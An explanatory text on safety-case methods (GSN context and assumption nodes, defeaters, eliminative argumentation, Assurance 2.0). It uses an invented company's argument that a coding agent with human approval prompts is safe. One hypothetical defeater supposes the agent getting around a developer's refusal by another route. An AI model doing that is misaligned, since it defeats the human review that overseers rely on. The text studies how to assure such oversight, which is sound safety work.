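| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A reference to information, or a statement, that shows how to read a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author relies on and deliberately does not support |
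| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for stating a goal or choosing a strategy |

Two kinds of arrow link these elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs down from a goal to its support, which may be other goals, a strategy that leads to other goals, or a solution. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means that the author has not yet developed that part of the argument.

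The rules don't allow a SupportedBy arrow to start at an assumption, so an author who wants to give evidence for an assumption must turn it into a goal. They also don't allow an InContextOf arrow to start at a solution, so an assumption about how a company ran a test must be attached to a goal or strategy above the evidence.

Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the node they are attached to, so the author does not need to repeat them. A justification applies only to its own node. If the company attached the assumption "developers have had security training" to its top goal, every goal below would rely on it, including goals several pages later. The same sentence in a justification would only explain why the author had stated that one goal.

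An assumption also makes a claim conditional. SCSC explains that a goal with an assumption holds in a context where the assumption is true. If the assumption is false, the author has claimed nothing about the reader's actual situation.

GSN also has a rule that nothing in the argument beneath a goal should contradict or undermine the goal's relationship with its context. If the context is supervised use, for example, a lower goal can't rely on results from sessions with automatic approval. But the rule applies only to what the author has written, so if developers stop reading approval prompts, the context becomes false without creating any contradiction in the diagram.

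### The company's argument as a diagram

Suppose the invented company redraws its short argument in GSN. Its author knows that a claim needs a context and adds one.

| Node | Element | Text | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The coding agent is acceptably safe for the company's 50 developers to use | Top |
| C1 | Context | Developer-supervised use | Beside G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each identified hazard | Below G1 |
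| C2 | Context | The company's hazard list | Beside S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The agent runs no destructive commands | Below S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Log of the eight-week trial | Below G2 |

This branch shows the problem, though a full version would have a goal for every listed hazard, such as leaked passwords. The branch looks more careful than the original three sentences and mentions supervision, but it still contains no claim that anyone will read the prompts.

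### Where human review can hide

The wording of G2 hides some of the argument's reliance on human review. G2 is partly a claim about developers, though it appears to be about the agent, because it remains true if the agent proposes a destructive command and a developer refuses it. A goal about the agent alone would be that the agent proposes no destructive commands.

The word "safe" in G1 can also hide the assumption of human review. SCSC lets authors leave "safe" undefined in a top goal because the argument below shows what they mean by it. In this branch, "safe" means that no destructive command ran while ten people were answering prompts.

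The context node is a more obvious place to look for a hidden assumption. "Developer-supervised use" could limit the claim to supervised use, which is a proper use of a context node. It could also mean that the developers do supervise the agent, which belongs in an assumption node. SCSC gives a similar example, in which an author claims that a system fails less than once in a million years and adds, as context, that it has no common-mode failures (several parts failing in the same way). The claim depends on that statement being true, so the author should have used an assumption node. A context node that contains only a noun phrase is supposed to refer to a document or other artifact. C1 refers to none, which is a small clue that the company may have misused the node.

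An author could also put the premise in the strategy, for example by changing S1 to "argument over the hazards that remain after developer approval". That wording implies that approval removes the other hazards. A strategy should only describe the reasoning, and an author should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic. Deleting this one would remove the only mention of approval. SCSC warns that the goals below can't properly support a claim inside a strategy, so the claim goes undeveloped and unacknowledged. In its example, SCSC changes the strategy "Interlocks used" to "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks", which leaves the claims about interlocks to the goals.

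Readers can miss a correctly stated assumption when a goal inherits it from higher in the argument. Suppose the argument about the agent is one branch of a larger argument about the company's software, and that the larger argument's top goal has the assumption "staff follow the security policy". The policy tells developers to read every prompt. G2 inherits that assumption, but someone reading only G2's page will not see it. When an argument continues on another page, the rules require an exact copy of the element that joins the two pages, but not of the assumptions that element inherits.

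GSN gives more protection when authors divide an argument into modules, which are separate arguments that can cite one another. An agent's vendor might publish a module with the goal "the agent takes no destructive actions" and state higher in the argument the assumption that a user reviews each action. The module's interface, which lists what other arguments can use, must include all the context and assumptions that apply to the goal, even inherited ones. A company that cites the goal also asserts that the vendor's context is consistent with its own. This would bring the assumption to the company's attention if the vendor had written it down.

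Finally, the step from G2 to Sn1 is another "leap of faith" because it leaves out the conditions under which the evidence was gathered. In one of SCSC's examples, an author claims that a plant meets a requirement for defense in depth and cites only "plant design", so readers can't tell which features of the design meet the requirement. The goal directly above a solution should state exactly what the evidence shows. For the company, that goal might be "no destructive command ran while ten developers answered the agent's prompts for eight weeks". Readers can then see that the next step up extends the claim from ten developers to 50 and drops the prompts.

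### Writing down the basis of a claim

GSN comes with a procedure for building an argument from the top down, which Tim Kelly set out in his doctoral thesis at York. The author follows six steps:

1. Identify a goal.
2. Define the basis on which the goal is stated.
3. Identify a strategy for supporting it.
4. Define the basis on which the strategy is stated.
5. Elaborate the strategy into new goals, and return to step 1 for each.
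6. Where a goal needs no further breakdown, identify the evidence for it.

The author adds context and assumptions in steps 2 and 4. In step 2, the author records what a reader needs to know about the system, its surroundings and the terms in the goal. To do this, the author looks for undefined terms, such as "use" in G1. An author who defined "use" carefully would have to decide whether it included automatic approval, and would then be close to noticing the human-review premise.

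In step 4, the author repeats this search for the strategy and adds assumptions and justifications. SCSC describes the assumptions as assertions about the system, its operating context, its users or its environment on which the strategy depends. The human-review premise is an assertion about users, so step 4 is a natural place for it. But the procedure is much more specific about finding undefined terms than about finding assumptions. It tells authors to record any significant assumptions they made when choosing the strategy, which doesn't help an author who is unaware of having made one. The standard's example of an industrial press has five context nodes and no assumptions at the end of step 4, although several of the hazards involve operators getting trapped.

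The company worked in the opposite direction, starting with a trial and then looking for a claim it could support. SCSC has a seven-step method for this situation, which it recommends only for people experienced with GSN. The author asks what each item of evidence shows and builds goals upward from the answers. After adding each goal, the author looks back down the argument and checks, among other things, whether the step relied on any assumption. This check can reveal, for example, that an argument depends on a competent person having carried out its fault tree analysis, a study of the combinations of faults that could cause a failure.

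That premise is about people, and the author finds it by examining an inference rather than looking for an undefined word. Asking the same question would help the company more than step 4 does. What did the author rely on to get from "no destructive command ran in the trial" to "the agent runs no destructive commands"? One answer is that the 50 developers will treat prompts as the ten did.

### Reviewing the diagram

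The standard also describes a staged review, which SCSC presents as four steps and then extends with an audit of the evidence. The order runs from easy to difficult:

1. **Comprehension.** The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. **Well-formedness.** The reviewer looks for structural errors such as circular reasoning, unsupported claims and disconnected fragments. Software can do some of this.
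3. **Expressive sufficiency.** The reviewer asks whether the author has explained the argument well enough for a reader to understand it fully.
4. **Criticism and defeat.** The reviewer asks whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion.

The company's diagram would probably pass the first two steps, because its arrows are all of permitted kinds, nothing is circular, and the branch ends in evidence. A strict reviewer might object to the wording of C1.

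Step 3 includes an explicit check for missing elements, but only those whose absence "prevents our gaining a full understanding of the argument". A reviewer at this step should ask what "destructive" and "supervised" mean. The check can still miss an unstated human-review premise, because the argument can be clear without it. The company's original three sentences left that premise out, and part of the problem was that everyone still understood them.

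The premise is more likely to come up in step 4, where SCSC asks reviewers to consider, among other things, how relevant the evidence is. It warns against using tests of an earlier software version to support a claim about a later one. Using ten developers' results to support a claim about 50 developers is a similar problem. Reviewers should also ask whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. For example, a driver traveling at 80 miles an hour seems to be speeding, but isn't if the road is private. In G2, the log could be accurate and the agent still dangerous if the developers had refused the dangerous commands.

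A reviewer has to think of that possibility, and SCSC acknowledges that recognizing what an argument omits takes extensive knowledge of the field. The guidance also suggests stopping the review when a problem at one step would cause trouble at later ones, so a reviewer may return an unclear diagram to its author several times before anyone attempts step 4.

The reviewer may also find an unstated assumption when auditing the evidence, which means checking that each item exists and supports the claim above it. A reviewer who reads the trial log, rather than just confirming that the company has one, might find refused commands and ask what they were.

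### Two reviewers and one context node

Reviewers can fail to check even a premise that appears in the diagram if they disagree about what its node means. Graydon (2014) argues in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that context nodes can easily lead to this mistake.

The authoritative definitions of a context node allow several readings. Graydon considers the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" with the context "Control System Definition". The argument's author may be claiming that the system in operation matches the definition, identifying which system the argument is about, or telling readers where to find details.

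The second premise is that these readings affect the argument differently. A claim that the real system matches the definition could be false, so someone must check it. Identifying the system is a clarification, which can't be true or false. Pointing to a document has an unpredictable effect, because readers may look up anything in it.

The third premise is that experts were already using context nodes in conflicting ways. The standard prohibited authors from using context for information that supports a claim. Yet in a method that Graydon himself had published in 2011 with Richard Hawkins, Kelly and John Knight, attaching a hazard list as context amounted to claiming that it was the right list for the system and that it was fit for its purpose, which included being complete.

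The last premise is that several people may review different parts of a large argument. One reviewer may think the hazard list only explains a term and see nothing to check. Another, reviewing a lower part of the argument, may take the list as a claim and assume a colleague has already checked it. The system could then enter service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

Graydon describes the same failure for a system's operating context. One reader thinks the node only limits the situations the argument covers. Another reads the document the node refers to, finds a statement about how people will use the system, and assumes a reviewer has confirmed it.

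C1 could easily cause this. The reviewer of the top goal reads "developer-supervised use" as a limit on the claim. The reviewer of the trial log sees that the argument is about supervised use and takes the supervision as established. Both interpretations are reasonable, but neither reviewer asks whether the 50 developers read their prompts.

Published definitions and examples strongly support the first three premises. The final step is less certain because both scenarios are hypothetical, and Graydon does not report a real review that failed in this way. Reviewers could avoid the mistake without changing the notation if they talked to each other or kept a list of who checked each node.

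Graydon proposes using context nodes only to explain terms. Each node would contain a phrase and its meaning, separated by a colon, and readers would judge the argument as if the meaning had replaced the phrase. An author could not give one phrase two meanings in the same part of an argument or define a phrase in terms of itself. Anything that could be false would go elsewhere. In a reworked argument about an insulin pump, for example, the claim that the hazard list is complete becomes a separate goal that needs its own support. Graydon notes that the claim could go in a justification instead, but it would then affect more of the argument and make the argument harder to change and review.

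Under this rule, C1 could not stay as it is, because G1 does not contain the phrase that C1 is supposed to explain. The author would have to rewrite both:

- **G1:** The coding agent is acceptably safe for the company's 50 developers in supervised use.
- **C1:** Supervised use: use in which a developer examines each proposed command and refuses the destructive ones in time.

If we replace the phrase with its meaning, the claim becomes that the agent is safe for the 50 developers when a developer examines each command and refuses the destructive ones in time. That conditional claim may well be true, but it leaves open whether the 50 developers will use the agent that way. The company also needs to claim that they will, which is the human-review premise.

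The substitution is a useful test even for people who do not adopt the rest of the proposal. It makes diagrams wordier, which Graydon considers acceptable for the sake of clarity. The test cannot be applied if the author never wrote a context node about supervision, because there is nothing to substitute.

### What changed in Version 3

Graydon criticized features of Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) that remain in Version 3, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021). A context node can still be either a reference or a statement. The rules still describe a contextual statement as making an assertion, while the guidance still forbids using context to support a claim. Version 3's summary of changes lists no new definition of context.

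Version 1 explained only in its guidance that context applies to the argument below it, but Version 3 makes this part of the formal definition. This makes the ambiguity about C1's meaning matter more, because C1 now applies to G2 by definition, whichever meaning is intended.

SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* also moves away from Graydon's position. It explains how to translate GSN into the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common format for exchanging assurance cases. A context node that refers to a document becomes a pointer to that document, but one that contains an explanatory statement becomes an "axiomatic" claim. The translation would mark the sentence "developers supervise every use of the agent" as axiomatic if it appeared in a context node, as "assumed" in an assumption node, and as needing support in an undeveloped goal, even though the sentence is equally likely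 to be false in each case.

Graydon's proposal has had more influence on SACM. Draft text for the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4* cites the 2014 paper and defines context as a phrase and its interpretation. Unlike the proposal, however, the draft lets an author leave the interpretation blank and refer to a document instead, which brings back the problem of readers finding different things in the same document.

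Version 3's most relevant addition is the assurance claim point, a small solid square that an author can place on an arrow, or on a node that refers to a document or other artifact. It indicates that a separate argument gives reasons for confidence at that point. SCSC illustrates it with an insulin pump whose top goal has the pump's design documentation as context. A claim point on the node concerns whether the documentation is trustworthy, for instance whether it is the correct version, while one on the arrow concerns whether it is appropriate for this argument. It might not be appropriate, because a patient could have altered the pump so that it no longer matches its documentation. The reasons given for confidence are that the patients are generally responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

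The tampering example resembles the company's problem because an author identifies a premise about users by asking what could make a context inappropriate. A claim point on the arrow from G1 to C1 would require an argument that the 50 developers will in fact supervise the agent. Another on the arrow from G2 to Sn1 would require reasons to think that a log of ten developers' work supports a claim about 50.

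Claim points address part of Graydon's concern because both reviewers can see that C1 needs checking and where to find the argument for it. But they don't settle what a context node means, and authors decide where to put claim points. An author who sees no difficulty with "developer-supervised use" is unlikely to mark it with one. SCSC acknowledges that Version 3 does not clearly explain how its new features interact with the guidance from earlier versions.

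### The premise as a goal and as an assumption

The company can now write the human-review premise openly. One option is to make it a goal that still needs support:

- **G2:** The agent runs no destructive commands.
  - **G3:** No destructive command ran in the ten developers' eight-week trial.
    - **Sn1:** Log of the trial.
  - **G4:** The 50 developers will stop destructive commands in time. *(Undeveloped)*

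In this version, a reader can see that the argument depends on the developers and that the company has not yet given evidence about them. The diamond under G4 marks the gap, so both people and software can find it easily. Because each goal should contain only one claim, the author also has a reason to split G4 into the separate claims that make up human review, such as the claim that every relevant command reaches a person. Some of these may be easy to support and others impossible.

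The rewritten argument also shows that the trial contributes little. G2 would follow without the trial if the company could establish G4, and if it can't, G3 only records the results of ten other people. The company could instead replace G4 with the goal that the agent proposes no destructive commands. The argument would then depend less on developers, but the company would need to look closely at the refused prompts.

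The other option is to attach the same sentence to G2 as an assumption:

- **G2:** The agent runs no destructive commands.
  - *In the context of* **A1:** The 50 developers will stop destructive commands in time.
  - **G3:** No destructive command ran in the ten developers' eight-week trial.
    - **Sn1:** Log of the trial.

Here a reader learns that the company relies on its developers and has chosen not to justify that reliance. But the diagram now looks finished, because it has no diamond and its only branch ends in evidence. A hurried reader may not notice that G2 is now a claim about developers who stop destructive commands.

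The assumption's position also matters. Attached to G2, it covers only destructive commands, but attached to G1 it would also apply to the goals for every other hazard, including hazards that the developers' attention can't prevent, such as an allow-listed command that leaks a password without producing a prompt.

If the company later tests its developers, it will need to replace A1 with a goal before it can attach the results as evidence. It might prefer to keep A1 and add a claim point to it, but the sources differ on whether this is allowed. SCSC's summary of changes lists assumptions among the elements that can have a claim point, while the standard mentions only elements that refer to an artifact. The standard does allow a claim point on the arrow leading to A1.

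GSN would not have required the company to draw either version. A diagram with only G1, S1, G2 and Sn1 follows the notation's rules but contains nothing about human review. SCSC points out that GSN documents the argument an author asserts and does not establish that the argument is true. Someone found the premise only by asking what a word covered, what a step relied on, or how the agent could still be dangerous if the log was accurate. SCSC recommends that authors and reviewers deliberately challenge arguments in this way, and Version 3 adds symbols for recording the challenges.

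## Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. In eliminative argumentation, people look for defeaters as they build an argument, and they become more confident in its conclusion as they remove them. They must write down the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim and ask when that rule would fail. At the invented company, the rule could fail if developers stopped reading their prompts. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sets out the approach.

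### Confidence by elimination

The approach rests on eliminative induction, which goes back to Francis Bacon. In 1620, Bacon criticized people who supported a general rule by listing cases that fit it. He thought that support should grow with the number of relevant circumstances in which the rule had held, and that a single counterexample was enough to refute it.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later worked out the idea in detail. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) recounts his example of von Frisch, who tested whether bees can tell colors apart. Von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees came back to it. They might have been following the cardboard's shape or smell, so he varied those too. Repeating the first test could have exposed a mistake in it, but no number of repetitions would have ruled out shape or smell.

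By this standard, the company's 16,000 prompts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same ten developers answered all of them. Another eight weeks with those developers would double the log but would not test what happens when other people answer the prompts.

Goodenough and his co-authors write an ordinary inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the remaining letters are defeaters. The list is left open because nobody ever knows all the defeaters. In their view, an argument and its evidence justify a claim, but only removing defeaters justifies believing it. A successful test therefore gives little reason to believe a claim until someone identifies which defeater the test removes.

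### Three kinds of defeater

The philosopher Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate all three with an argument adapted from Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example about Harry | Example from the company's trial |
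|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | A destructive command runs because nobody read the prompt |
| Undermining | The evidence (or any premise) | Harry was born in London | The log misses commands that raised no prompt |
| Undercutting | The inference rule | Both of Harry's parents were foreigners at the time | The trial was clean because its users read their prompts, which later users may not |

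A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, so if the defeater is true, the claim is false. Pollock defines the term more loosely, as any reason for denying the claim. An undercutting defeater describes a condition under which the claim could be false even though the premises are true, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, the possibility that Harry's parents were foreigners undercuts the claim that he is a British citizen, but he could have become one later by living in Britain.

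The definition of an undermining defeater varies. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and his co-authors say that it invalidates a premise, which can be evidence or a lower-level claim, but their summary table mentions only evidence. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) also defines it as a doubt about evidence. The difference matters when the doubt concerns a lower-level claim. Suppose the company claims that all its developers have had security training, and a reviewer objects that five have not. Under the broad definition, this objection undermines any argument that uses the claim as a premise, whereas under the narrow one it rebuts the claim itself. The narrow definition is easier to apply to a large argument because each doubt then belongs in only one place in the argument.

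One published example of an undermining defeater is about human review. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, considers static analysis, in which software searches a program's code for errors without running it. People then review the possible errors it finds. Goodenough lists the possibility that a reviewer overlooked a real error as a reason to doubt a report of no errors.

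### How to build the argument

The 2013 paper applies the method to the keypad of a medical device. The authors call the resulting diagram a confidence map. It contains claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters, and an author builds it as follows:

1. State a claim and ask what would show that it is false. Write each answer as a rebutting defeater that begins with "Unless".
2. Find evidence that would remove the defeater, and ask why that evidence might be wrong. Write each answer as an undermining defeater that begins with "But".
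3. Write out the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, and ask when it would not hold. Each answer is an undercutting defeater, again beginning with "Unless".
4. Answer each defeater with further evidence or a new claim, and look for defeaters of the answer.

Goodenough and colleagues find it useful to list the defeaters at one level before working out how to remove any of them. Otherwise, the person writing the argument may think only of defeaters that the available evidence can remove.

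The keypad example shows what the third step adds. An earlier safety argument claimed that the markings on the keys were unambiguous and cited logs that recorded no user errors. The confidence map states the rule this argument left unstated, that if users made no errors, the markings are unambiguous. It then lists three ways the rule could fail: there may have been too few trials, atypical users, or atypical conditions. It treats the first doubt as removed and leaves the other two open. The same two doubts apply to the company's log.

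An author could go on raising doubts forever. Goodenough and his co-authors say an author may stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt is credible. Their later work, which Graydon describes, separates two ways of stopping. An author marks an inference rule "OK" if it is a tautology, which has no exceptions, and uses "assumed OK" where looking for another doubt seems unproductive. A reviewer can challenge an "assumed OK" mark because it is a judgment. If the company marked "developers will read their prompts" as assumed OK, that would be much the same as putting the sentence in a GSN assumption node.

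Some defeaters turn out to be true. If a system fails at low temperatures, for example, its makers can fix it or limit their claim to temperatures above freezing. Similarly, the company could find a way to keep developers attentive, or claim only that the agent is safe while they are attentive. Later evidence can also reinstate a defeater that an author had removed.

### The defeater tree for the company's trial

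The company's argument about destructive commands gives the following tree:

- **C1:** The agent runs no destructive commands when the 50 developers use it.
  - **R1:** Unless a destructive command runs because nobody read the prompt.
    - **Ev1:** Log of the trial, showing no destructive commands.
      - **UM1:** But the log misses commands that raised no prompt.
  - **IR1:** If no destructive command ran in the trial, none will run in later use.
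    - **UC1:** Unless the trial was clean because its users read their prompts, which later users may not.

R1 mentions reading, but it doesn't bring out the human-review premise by itself, because the author can answer it by pointing to the log, which shows that no destructive command ran. UM1 is a useful objection to that answer, because commands on the allow-list run without a prompt and a log of prompts would omit them. The company could deal with UM1 by checking the command history on each developer's machine. That would give it an accurate log but no reason to think that later users will read their prompts.

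UC1 is different because a better log can't answer it. It accepts that the trial was clean and offers an explanation that may not apply to the next 50 people. To remove UC1, the company has to establish something about those people or about what the agent proposed during the trial. The first option requires the human-review premise, which now has to appear as a claim (C2) with defeaters of its own:

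- **UC1:** Unless the trial was clean because its users read their prompts, which later users may not.
  - **C2:** The 50 developers will stop destructive commands in time.
    - **R2:** Unless a destructive command matches the allow-list and runs without a prompt.
    - **R3:** Unless the prompt does not show what the command will do.
    - **R4:** Unless developers approve commands without reading them.
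    - **R5:** Unless developers read a command and do not recognize the harm.
    - **IR2:** If none of these happens, the developers will stop destructive commands in time.
      - **UC2:** Unless human review can fail in some other way.

The company could test R4 and R5 with harmless imitations of destructive commands. A good result would raise new doubts. For example, the developers might have known about the test, or the imitations might have been easier to spot than real ones. The company would need to answer these doubts before relying on the result.

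The second option is to replace C2 with the claim that the agent proposed no destructive commands during the trial and support it with the refused prompts. This option has its own undercutting defeater, because the later developers may give the agent riskier work. It probably takes less work than the first option, since the company already has the prompts.

### Counting the defeaters

If an author has identified n defeaters and removed i of them, Goodenough and his co-authors write the confidence in the claim as i|n, read as "i out of n", and call it a Baconian probability. Unlike a fraction, 2|4 can't be reduced to 1|2, because that would mean the author had identified two defeaters instead of four.

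The count is also very different from the probability that the claim is true. In one of their examples, a program has four blocks of instructions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error that makes the block fail every time it runs. Before testing, the chance that the program has no such error is 0.999^4, or about 99.6%. After one successful test that runs three of the blocks, it is 99.9%. If each block is a possible source of doubt, the same test raises the count from 0 out of 4 to 3 out of 4. The probability barely changes because the program probably had no such error to begin with, but the authors think the count better explains what the test contributed.

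When an author refines a defeater into more specific ones, only the specific ones count. UM1 therefore replaces R1 in the company's first tree, and the count might go as follows.

| Step | Defeaters that count | Removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company draws the first tree | UM1, UC1 | None | 0 out of 2 |
| It checks the log against command histories and finds nothing missing | UM1, UC1 | UM1 | 1 out of 2 |
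| It develops UC1 | UM1, R2, R3, R4, R5, UC2 | UM1 | 1 out of 6 |
| It abolishes the allow-list, so every command raises a prompt | The same six | UM1, R2 | 2 out of 6 |
| It makes prompts show the contents of any script | The same six | UM1, R2, R3 | 3 out of 6 |

The score falls at the third step, although the company has learned something and the agent is no more dangerous than before. The score improves at the fourth step, but developers now face more prompts, so they are more likely to approve commands without reading them. The count treats R2 and R4 as separate doubts and can't show that removing one makes the other worse.

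### Objections to the count

Some defeaters matter more than others, but the score counts them equally. After the last step, the company still has to deal with R4 and R5, the doubts that Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands bears on most directly. The company would also have scored 3 out of 6 if it had solved those two problems and left the prompts and the allow-list alone.

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged this in 2012 and said that the number should reflect how likely or important each defeater is. Graydon reports that they later decided weights were not essential, since developers would leave out trivial defeaters just as they leave extremely unlikely hazards out of a safety case. Leaving out trivial defeaters prevents someone from raising the score by rebutting them, but the remaining defeaters can still differ in importance.

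The list of defeaters may also be incomplete. An author who thinks of only two doubts and removes both scores 2 out of 2, which Goodenough and his co-authors call total confidence. They reply that hazard lists have the same limitation and that people always have to decide when they have considered enough. Their method at least records what people considered, so a reviewer can see what is missing. This is a fair defense of using such a list, but it doesn't justify trusting the score.

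A related objection is that a conscientious reviewer makes the score worse. If the company's reviewer added a seventh doubt, that the agent may get around a refusal by another route, the score would fall from 3 out of 6 to 3 out of 7. Goodenough and his co-authors consider the total less interesting and advise readers to look mainly at the residual doubt, meaning the defeaters that remain, but that would also get worse, rising from three to four. The change is a reasonable record of what the company now knows, but the score would be a bad basis for rewarding a safety team, because the team could protect it by not looking for problems.

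Scores for different arguments are not comparable either. The program with four blocks has two possible paths through it, and the successful test covers one of them. An argument about paths would score 1 out of 2 and an argument about blocks 3 out of 4, although both rely on the same test and leave one source of doubt. The authors themselves give this example as a warning.

Graydon thinks the problem arose when Goodenough and his co-authors changed Cohen's definition. Cohen ordered his tests by importance, and each test included all the conditions of the earlier ones, so passing a higher-numbered test meant better support. The numbers were ranks, and adding them made no sense. Goodenough and his co-authors count defeaters that have no such order, and they combine the counts from different parts of an argument. They say that removing two of three defeaters gives more support than removing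 one, which is true if the two include the one. But if the company removed R2 and R3 in one version of its plan and only R4 in another, the first version would score higher without being shown to be safer. Graydon recommends renaming the measure and clearly warning that researchers still need to study its validity.

NASA also published a broader criticism of numerical confidence, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), which examined twelve techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, which combine conditional probabilities, and one uses weighted averages. The other six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelieving a claim from lacking information about it. For nine techniques, Graydon and Holloway found a counterexample in which the technique gives an implausible result. In some of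 these, the calculation hides missing evidence or evidence against the claim. In others, the result depends on an arbitrary choice about how broadly to define a hazard. For the remaining three techniques, they had no worked example suitable to adapt.

Only two of the twelve techniques had empirical support, from an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway found neither study strong enough to justify using a technique to decide whether a system is safe to release. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them for that purpose.

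The defeater count was not among the twelve, so the counterexamples do not refute it, but two of the weaknesses still apply. A score of 19 out of 20 does not show which doubt remains, and the example of blocks and paths shows that the score depends on how the author divides up the argument. The call for validation also applies, since Goodenough and his co-authors offered worked examples and said that the method still needed practical tests. The defeaters are still worth writing down, because the company would learn far more from the sentence "developers may approve commands without reading them" than from the score.

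### Defeaters in a positive argument

Assurance 2.0, a more recent approach to assurance cases, uses defeaters without making them the main argument. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) prefer a positive argument, in which evidence and reasoning support the claim directly. They recognize that the people who judge such arguments are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. To counter this bias, they want developers to use defeaters to raise doubts deliberately.

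In this approach, a reviewer can attach a vague doubt ("I think there's something missing here") to any part of an argument. While the doubt is open, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. At the company, a single doubt about whether developers had refused destructive commands would leave the top claim, that the agent is acceptably safe, unsupported. The reviewer wouldn't have to prove that any developer had refused one.

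Investigation can end in several ways:

- **Someone refutes the defeater.** The original argument stands, and the defeater can stay in the file as commentary for later reviewers.
- **Someone confirms it.** The authors must change the argument, and perhaps the system.
- **The authors accept it as a residual risk.** They must explain why the risk is small enough to tolerate.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the process with an electrician who has installed a new light. The positive argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. One defeater is the objection that this is not enough, because any of the three might work now and soon fail. Investigating it shows that "OK" meant only "OK now", so the authors should say how long the light must last and add support for that. The company's use of "safe" left a condition unstated in the same way.

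Assurance 2.0 can also represent an eliminative argument. An author attaches an "exact" defeater, the precise negation of a claim, and then tries to refute it. For example, refuting "the light is faulty" shows that the light is not faulty. Bloomfield and colleagues call all other defeaters exploratory. Authors use these only to question the main argument, whereas an exact defeater is a step in it.

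Both sides want authors to look for doubts, and both accept that the search may miss some. They disagree mainly about what justifies belief in a conclusion. Goodenough and his co-authors think belief is justified by removing defeaters, so the defeaters have to stay at the center of the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues think belief should rest on a written justification for each step, good enough that no credible new information would change the verdict. In their view, a defeater plays no further part in the reasoning once it has been refuted.

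The two approaches also treat unfinished arguments differently. Goodenough and his co-authors would give the company partial confidence, such as 3 out of 6. In Assurance 2.0, an argument stays open as long as any defeater is active. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate numerical confidence to decide where to put more effort, but their verdict depends on whether the argument is sound. Their default method for calculating confidence adds up the doubts. If an assessor were 95% confident in each of the seven claims that must hold for a person to stop a harmful command, the total doubt would be 35%, leaving 65% confidence that a person would stop it.

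The eliminative method has an advantage in finding the human-review premise because the people writing the argument must ask when each inference rule would fail. The Assurance 2.0 software treats a step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers and reviewers to examine the justification for every step, but if nobody at the company thought to question the step from the trial to later use, the software would not flag it. Their report also leaves the systematic search for defeaters to later work. But once someone raises the doubt, Assurance 2.0 is stricter, because the company can't offset it with progress elsewhere.

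One of their tests for evidence would help the company even before anyone raised a doubt. They ask authors to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The earlier calculation about the clean log was a comparison of this kind, and it showed that the log was weak evidence.

### Challenges and defeated nodes in GSN

Authors who already use GSN can add defeaters to their diagrams without changing notation. Version 3 has a "dialectic" extension, in which a dashed arrow with an open head means "challenges". The arrow starts at a goal if the objection is a claim, or at a solution if it is evidence. It can point to any element or to another arrow. A large X over an element or arrow marks it as defeated.

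SCSC warns that authors can easily aim a challenge at the wrong target, for instance by attacking sound evidence when the real problem is the inference from it. The company's diagram shows the difference. The doubt that the log omits some commands is a challenge to Sn1, the log itself. The doubt about later users belongs on the arrow from G2, "the agent runs no destructive commands", to Sn1:

- **G2** is supported by **Sn1**, the log of the eight-week trial.
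- **CG1** challenges the arrow from G2 to Sn1: the ten developers refused destructive commands that the 50 may approve.

CG1 is an incomplete challenge until someone supports it. If the company read the refused prompts and found destructive commands, it could cite them as evidence for CG1 and put an X on the arrow from G2 to Sn1. The log would remain valid, but it would no longer support G2. If the prompts contained no such commands, they would be evidence against CG1. The company would then put the X on CG1 and on its dashed arrow, and the support for G2 would survive this objection.

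If an inference relies on several goals together, an author can't challenge just one of the arrows. The author must challenge a strategy node that represents the whole inference, adding one if it doesn't already exist.

The notation does not determine what happens to the rest of the argument. If G2 loses the log, other evidence might still support it, or both G2 and the top goal might fail. SCSC leaves this to expert judgment and expects that authors will more often rewrite the argument. The effect of a new challenge also depends on the team's process. In SCSC's example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target recovers only if someone defeats the challenge. SCSC also allows a process in which the team investigates the doubt first. A company should record which process it uses, because otherwise one reader may take an unanswered challenge as a refutation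 and another as a question.

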